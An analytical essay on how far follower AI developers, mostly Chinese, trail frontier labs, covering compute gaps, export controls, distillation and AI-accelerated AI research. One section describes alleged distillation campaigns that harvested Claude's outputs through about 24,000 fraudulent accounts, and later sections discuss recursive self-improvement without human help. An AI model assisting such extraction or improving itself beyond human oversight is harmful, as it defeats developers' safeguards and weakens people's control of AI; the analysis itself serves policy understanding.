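| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models on the ECI | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Raschka, notable open-weight models at release | 130 days (January 2025) | 95 days (July 2026), 64 days (November 2026) |
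| Dborin, average over 18 benchmarks and indexes | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| CAISI, Chinese models overall | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |

A constant lag fits these results best. Two of the five measures barely changed. The other three fell, but their later figures come from models tested around the time of a strong release, when the lag is at its lowest. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, longer than R1's lag almost two years earlier. But Ergo wasn't the leading open-weight model, so its lag is better evidence about American open-weight developers than about followers in general.

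There is less support for a growing lag. Chinese models were 14 months behind in May 2024, and no general index has shown a lag close to that since. The best evidence that the lag is growing is Dborin's finding that it grew on most individual benchmarks, together with the longer lags on private and specialised tests. These results make it unlikely that followers will soon catch up on every kind of test. But the lag on the general indexes hasn't grown, as it should have by now if a feedback loop were strong enough to keep followers from catching up.

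Even with a constant lag in months, the gap in task length has grown. When the frontier's time horizon doubled every seven months, a leader four months ahead could do tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower could. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a leader with the same head start can do tasks 2.2 times as long.

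## How do followers keep up with less compute, and can that last?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of China's leading developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), spent together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's compute costs for the year add up to about $6.8 billion, so the two Chinese companies must have spent less than $700 million between them.

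Yet CAISI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the leaders in June 2026. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold deficit would put a follower about a year behind, and a six-month lag implies a deficit of only about threefold. On these rough numbers, Z.ai got at least three times as much out of its compute as the leaders did. The comparison is loose, because the spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and Z.ai may have divided its budget differently.

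A follower could make up for a lack of compute by finding better methods than the leader's, copying the leader's methods, or training on answers from the leader's models. These approaches narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. For example, if the leader has ten times as much compute and both become twice as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

### Finding better methods first

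Chinese developers have produced important methods of their own. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and MLA, a model design that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. A shortage of chips may encourage such work. A developer loses less when a risky idea fails in a small training run than in a very expensive one, so it has less reason to stick with methods it already knows.

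But developers need compute to find out which ideas work, and Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A follower with a tenth of the chips can test fewer ideas, and only at smaller scales, where some of the best ideas produce little benefit. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap that is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living.

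The transformer came from Google and the first reasoning model from OpenAI, both of which had plenty of compute. Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed that much compute. Still, on this record there is little reason to expect followers to invent ten times as much as leaders. When a follower does find a new method, it often publishes it, and the leaders can then use it on many more chips.

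### Copying the leader's methods

A follower can copy a system quickly even when the leader reveals little about it. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes, but at first described only the outline of its design. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, with roughly half the training compute. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

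Reasoning models spread in much the same way, with several developers releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Part of the saving comes from knowing that something can be done, which lets a research team put all its effort into one approach instead of spreading it over many that might fail.

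Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold compute deficit. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. At tenfold annual growth, the leader's effective compute would rise by almost 80% in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with copying, they still have to find out what works.

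Epoch AI also points out that ideas travel in both directions, since leaders read followers' papers and hire their researchers. But followers have more to learn from leaders than the other way round, and in the growth models with spillovers this difference alone is enough to keep the lag constant. Copying probably favours the follower, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Training on the leader's answers

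Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, throws out the answers that look wrong, and trains the student to produce the rest. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A company that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, so its student has to learn from that.

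A worked answer can teach a model much more than a grade can. In reinforcement learning, a weak model may fail a hard problem hundreds of times before it finds a solution it can learn from. A teacher model's answer supplies every step at once, and the developer can reuse it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a former Alibaba engineer who described this as the main attraction for companies short of compute. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

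DeepSeek published the clearest evidence of what distillation can do when it used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models. R1 is a large model but uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The table gives the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
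|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but little of its teacher's score on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A small model can apparently learn to work through school-style mathematics, but it has less room for the knowledge that science questions require. A developer can therefore make distillation look enormously or only moderately efficient by choosing the benchmark.

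The training itself took very little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, around one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. That comparison leaves out the largest share of the students' compute, which Alibaba had already used to pre-train the Qwen models on a huge amount of text. Without that pre-training, the students could have made little use of R1's answers.

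Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a better idea of how much compute distillation saves across many skills. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens, and so with about one-sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution here, because the developers also improved other parts of the training. OpenAI's small models also suggest a saving across many skills. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do worse when a question depends on remembering facts.

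Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can make a follower several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. Leaders also distil their own models into cheaper versions, but they can't buy access to a stronger model to learn from. Distillation therefore favours followers more clearly than any other way of making up for a lack of compute. A threefold efficiency gain would reduce a tenfold compute deficit to about 3.3-fold. At tenfold annual growth, that would cut the lag from 12 months to about six, close to the lag CAISI measured for Z.ai.

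### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

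If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens. That is more than 30 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models, and enough to matter a great deal. DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.5 billion tokens, though even a small number of grades can be useful.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a commentary in favour of sanctions. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, summarised by CyberScoop, accusing Chinese companies of routing millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The agencies also described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

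China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, but they trained their own models on internet text, often without the owners' consent.

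It is harder to settle how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have accused Chinese developers of distillation, aren't neutral, because they sell models that compete with Chinese ones, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls. Even Just Security, which wants sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation effort improved a model.

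Better evidence comes from what happens when the leaders block distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If both accounts are right, Z.ai depended on distillation enough for the safeguards to delay it, but could still improve its models by other means. This evidence covers only one company, and the explanation for the delay comes from one anonymous source.

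### Why a student can't overtake its teacher by imitation

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would be as good as the teacher, mistakes included. In practice it ends up somewhat worse, as every student in DeepSeek's experiment did. The student also arrives later, because the teacher has to exist before anyone can train on its answers, and by then the leader is usually training a better model. If the leader keeps its strongest model private or sells it only to chosen customers, the student has to learn from an older one.

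A follower that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers can do better by checking those answers first. Suppose the teacher has a 40% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt. If its attempts are independent, five of them will include at least one correct solution for about 92% of the problems. A developer that can recognise the correct solutions can train the student on those alone, and the student may then solve more problems on a single attempt than the teacher does. But the extra progress comes from the checking program, and the leader can do the same with its own model. Lambert points out that a model that reasons well across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, for which the follower has to build tasks and buy compute.

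Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than in use, because developers can choose training questions that resemble the tests. That would fit Chinese models' weaker results on private tests. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that these models' abilities may not last as leaders get better at detecting distillation.

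### How much compute does China have?

Published estimates put American compute at about five to more than 20 times China's. A US Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that the compute China owns in 2026 would be less than 5% of the American total.

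Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Chinese companies also use chips rented abroad, and King estimated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. China could then use compute equal to up to 8% of the American total, and the ratio would fall from 20 to between 12 and 13. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the compute available to Chinese firms with the compute installed in the United States and starts from a ratio of six.

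A country's total compute is an imperfect guide to how much any one developer has. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and they use much of it to serve customers around the world. China divides a smaller total among dozens of developers. A government that wanted one competitive model could concentrate the country's chips in a single company, leaving fewer for the others.

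China's own chip industry produces far less compute than Nvidia. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia does. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two shortfalls and find that Huawei produces about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that gives the same figure for 2026 and forecasts 2% for 2027. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

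In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Export controls prevent China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese firms also struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, in clusters of up to 15,488.

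### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Feith, a former national security official at the Hudson Institute, favours tighter controls. More recently, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis, citing its own data, said more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing capacity in 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts.

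If China lost a third of its compute, the compute ratio between the two countries would rise by half, say from six to nine. At tenfold annual growth, that would add about two months to the lag. Better enforcement wouldn't have this effect immediately, because it would stop new chips but leave existing ones running.

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad because American controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental. A company could use Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

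A rule from the US Commerce Department changed this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.
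- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, except for qualifying American buyers.

A leading model takes many thousands of chips to train, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run. The rule does not ban the business outright, so its effect will depend largely on how many licences the department grants.

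Sales to China itself follow a separate and less consistent policy. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December. It adopted case-by-case licensing for the H200 in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. No H200s had reached China by April, and Feith thinks Chinese reluctance may be as much the reason as American restrictions. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said in late November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

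### Two policies and two futures for Chinese chips

Rhodium Group projected how many times more compute the United States would have than China under two American policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The stricter one enforces the limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the projected ratios.

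| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower without any help from distillation would lag by about six months at a ratio of 3 and about 15 months at a ratio of 17. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, the lags would be about 10 and 24 months. Even in the worst of these cases, the follower would be about two years behind rather than permanently shut out, as long as the ratio stops rising.

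Strict export controls with fast Chinese chip production give a ratio of 5 in 2030, the same as loose controls with slow production. Much of the argument over these controls is about whether making them strict would cause China to produce more chips.

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology, though Nvidia would earn a great deal from those sales. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* maintains that controls have bought time but have also pushed Chinese firms towards domestic chips and more efficient methods. One sign of the move to domestic chips is that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

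Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the restrictions. On this view, looser controls would give China American chips without slowing its own programme. This is a fair point about motive, but a Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips has a much stronger reason to make its software work on Huawei's, and Chinese chipmakers learn from such customers. This would probably increase the number of Chinese chips only slowly, because chipmaking machines and memory would still be scarce. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch Nvidia.

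### Electricity and money

China has an advantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it ahead of a group of rich democracies in energy but far behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Cheap, plentiful power lets data centres run older, less efficient chips, and more of them. But power cannot replace chips that Chinese factories are unable to make, so this advantage would matter most if China's chip production rose sharply.

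The leaders have far more money than followers. Worldwide investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and American developers expect some individual data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows because most AI chips are still owned by others and used for other purposes. Within a few years, the two companies may be using so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. A follower's compute deficit would then stop widening, even if the follower had no more money than before.

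### Will the lag grow?

Several forecasts from late 2026 have Chinese models falling further behind, at least for a while. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that they could fall up to nine months back. According to a CNBC report that Tao cites, tighter access to Nvidia's chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, thinks stricter policies could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Epoch AI, which has less at stake, thought even before the November rule that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap may already be widening.

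These forecasts are plausible because the new measures restrict the two things that have helped Chinese developers most, rented chips and answers from American models. The restrictions could reinforce each other, since a developer also needs compute to train on what it distils. But a nine-month lag would be only slightly longer than the longest of the 2026 estimates, and earlier predictions that export controls would leave China far behind have not come true. Beyond 2030 the forecasts depend on Chinese chip production, and projections of that differ by more than a factor of three.

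Gul doubts that the lag is the right thing to watch. The United States has about three companies at the frontier, while dozens in China build competitive models. One of those may lead in a particular field, as ByteDance has in video generation. China also emphasizes practical uses more than building the most capable general model. Within a year of releasing its first model, the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

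Those figures exaggerate China's share of the world market, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. Adoption closes the lag only if it brings developers the money or data to build better models, but Chinese companies compete largely by charging less. The lag could matter less without shrinking, because a country could still gain more from AI than its rival by using slightly older models in more factories and offices.

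## Does AI that does AI research make a lead permanent?

A developer can use its best model to write research code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up work on the next model, the developer gets a better research assistant sooner, which helps it build the model after that. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its own successor without human help. No developer has reached that point. Schmidt's and Amodei's warnings in 2025 were based on this feedback loop, and developers and outside evaluators began to measure it in 2026.

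Anthropic argued in May 2026 that this loop favours whoever has the most compute. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the developer with the most chips should make the most discoveries, which then let it do more with the same chips. As models do more of the research, the developer also needs chips to run them. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which keeps the developer's models ahead.

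Anthropic's estimate that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on policy as well as this loop, because it assumes tighter chip controls and effective action against distillation. The lead is still growing in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, but China matches that year's new American models in 2029 or 2030, after a long delay for such a fast-moving field.

AI that does AI research could make a lead permanent only if it sped up research a great deal and followers could not get a similar speed-up. There is much more evidence about the speed-up than about whether followers can share it.

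### How much faster is research already?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the true gain.

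Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

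Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, producing eight times as much code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, then reducing coding time to zero would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that coding can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code adds little. One respondent to Kwa favoured the second explanation, describing a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

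Staff estimates are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging such effects. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely in April.

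### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR then looked at the models themselves for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered both released and unreleased models.

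The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

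According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, without AI's help Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A lower figure would also fit nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from adopting reasoning training a year after OpenAI. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration at that time.

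Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers", so the public can see the index but not METR's main reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that released models alone could show a single jump with Mythos Preview rather than a lasting acceleration, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump.

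Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

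### What OpenAI's agents can finish

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents had completed without human help 46% of the individual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

That is a smaller gain in research speed than it may seem. If people had to redo every failed task from scratch and checking took no time, handing these tasks to agents would have made the work about 1.3 times as fast in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. The actual speedup could be higher, because a failed attempt can still save a person some time, or lower, because checking takes time. Success rates also vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

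In its September report of the same title, OpenAI explains how it measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the mix can change as agents improve. If researchers now delegate harder work, agents have improved more than the figures indicate, but if researchers have learned to avoid the agents' weak points, agents have improved less. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning.

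Both companies' results indicate that AI already speeds up a lot of research work. But they measure different things, and only METR's estimate is about how fast the models improve.

### When the loop feeds itself

Faster research doesn't have to keep getting faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when it would. They start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. They then ask how much a 1% rise in A speeds up the discovery of further improvements, with the number of people and chips held fixed. In simplified notation, the answer is

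E = s + r·c

Here s is the direct effect of already having better algorithms. In most industries s is well below 1, because the easiest discoveries come first. A 1% rise in A raises AI capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by r%, so r·c is the contribution of AI that does research.

If E is exactly 1, algorithmic efficiency grows exponentially. Suppose its first doubling takes 12 months. With E at 0.5, the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that 24, so progress slows unless the developer adds people or chips. With E at 1.5, the next doublings take 8.5 months and then 6. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years, but E would fall before then because some other input would run short.

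Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, so a ten-point rise in the index would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at 9% a point and by about 4 at 15%.

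On these numbers, AI can speed up research considerably without the pace continuing to rise on its own. Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, two months before METR reported on Anthropic, and call it a rough calculation. They say the return has been increasing, so it might pass the threshold soon.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks the loop is already much stronger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving at two to three times their old rate. Improving algorithms takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that rate increase, or four to nine times. Cotra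 raises the figure to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

If that help grows with each new model, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and every step in it is uncertain. The METR figure it starts from could be 1.4 rather than 2, and this small change greatly affects the result. If compute and methods grow at the rates Fogelson and colleagues use, and capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve 3.4 times as fast. Raising it by a factor of 1.4 requires them to improve only about 1.9 times as fast. Squaring these numbers gives the required speed-up in labour, which is about 11 times for the doubling and under 4 times for the smaller increase.

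### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

The squaring step rests on the assumption that labour can partly replace experiments. A more sceptical view is that researchers split their time between working and waiting for experiments to finish, and that AI shortens only the work. The table compares Cotra's formula with a case in which working and waiting each took half the time before AI, with compute for experiments held constant.

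| Speed-up of research labour | Research speed-up if labour and compute count equally | Research speed-up if half the time was waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2 times |

In the last column, no number of AI researchers can more than double the pace. If methods at Anthropic are improving three times as fast, that column must leave something out. Either the company has much more compute for experiments than before, or AI helps people design experiments that need less of it. A speedup of 1.9 times, however, is just consistent with the sceptical view. The difference between METR's estimates for Anthropic alone and for all developers therefore matters a great deal to this dispute.

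OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is scarce. It ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown considerably. That August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. Astra's use of compute for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

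METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, so it is hard to tell how reliable it is. Over a longer period, Cunningham and colleagues expect electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy to limit compute. The work that AI does least well could also slow progress. Anthropic thinks that human review may become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that models may never learn the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

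There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but only weak evidence that AI-driven research can keep accelerating without more chips. If it can't, a large advantage in compute becomes more valuable, as Anthropic argues. A developer with few chips could get plenty of research ideas from its AI systems but couldn't test most of them.

### From a faster leader to a longer lag

Would a stronger loop leave followers further behind? Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader that gains 12 points a year on a capability index, and AI then doubles the leader's pace to 24. A follower with the same methods and compute would also speed up once it reached the level at which the leader sped up. The table compares this follower with one that never speeds up.

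| Time since the leader sped up | Lag and gap if the follower speeds up at the same level | Lag and gap if the follower never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months, 6 points | 6 months, 6 points |
| 6 months | 6 months, 12 points | 6 months, 12 points |
| 18 months | 6 months, 12 points | 12 months, 24 points |
| 30 months | 6 months, 12 points | 18 months, 36 points |

The two cases are identical for the first six months, because the follower is still covering ground that the leader covered at its old speed. During that time the gap in points doubles while the calendar lag stays the same. If five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the leader goes from handling tasks 2.3 times as long as the follower can to handling tasks 5.3 times as long. A follower can therefore be about to fall further behind even if its lag has been constant.

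Progress at Anthropic sped up around October 2025. Followers four to six months behind should have reached Anthropic's October level by about April 2026. If the frontier has moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast since October as it did before, and the followers haven't sped up, their lag should have grown by two to four months by December 2026. The published lags show no such increase, but they can swing by that much between follower releases. Unreleased models could also hide some of the increase.

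The loop makes the lag grow only if the leader gets more help from it than a follower gets at the same level of capability. One likely reason it would is that the leader has more compute. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A thousand researchers at that rate would use about $600 million worth over 250 working days, which is close to the most that MiniMax and Zhipu together could have spent on all their compute in 2025. Running a model costs its owner less than the list price, and cheap open-weight models can do some of the work. Even so, a follower with a model as good as the leader's old one could be unable to run nearly as many copies as the leader did.

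### Withheld models and borrowed ones

Leading labs also use their best models before anyone else can. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink names early access and large budgets for running models as the two ways OpenAI's advantage could compound. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview before its April 2026 release, which was limited to selected partners.

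But a follower that can rent the leader's models has a better research assistant than it could build. Suppose the follower's own models are six months behind, and the leader releases each new model after three months of internal use. The follower's researchers then work with an assistant only three months behind the leader's. Each release improves the follower's research, so the follower also gains from part of the leader's feedback loop. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using American models as tools for their own AI research, and in its unfavourable scenario for 2028, continued access of this kind helps them approach parity.

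A follower can't count on access to the leader's models. The leader can refuse to serve the follower, limit what it may do with the models, or keep the strongest ones private for longer. The leader gains more from these restrictions as AI research becomes more valuable, but withholding a model also means giving up revenue it may need to pay for chips.

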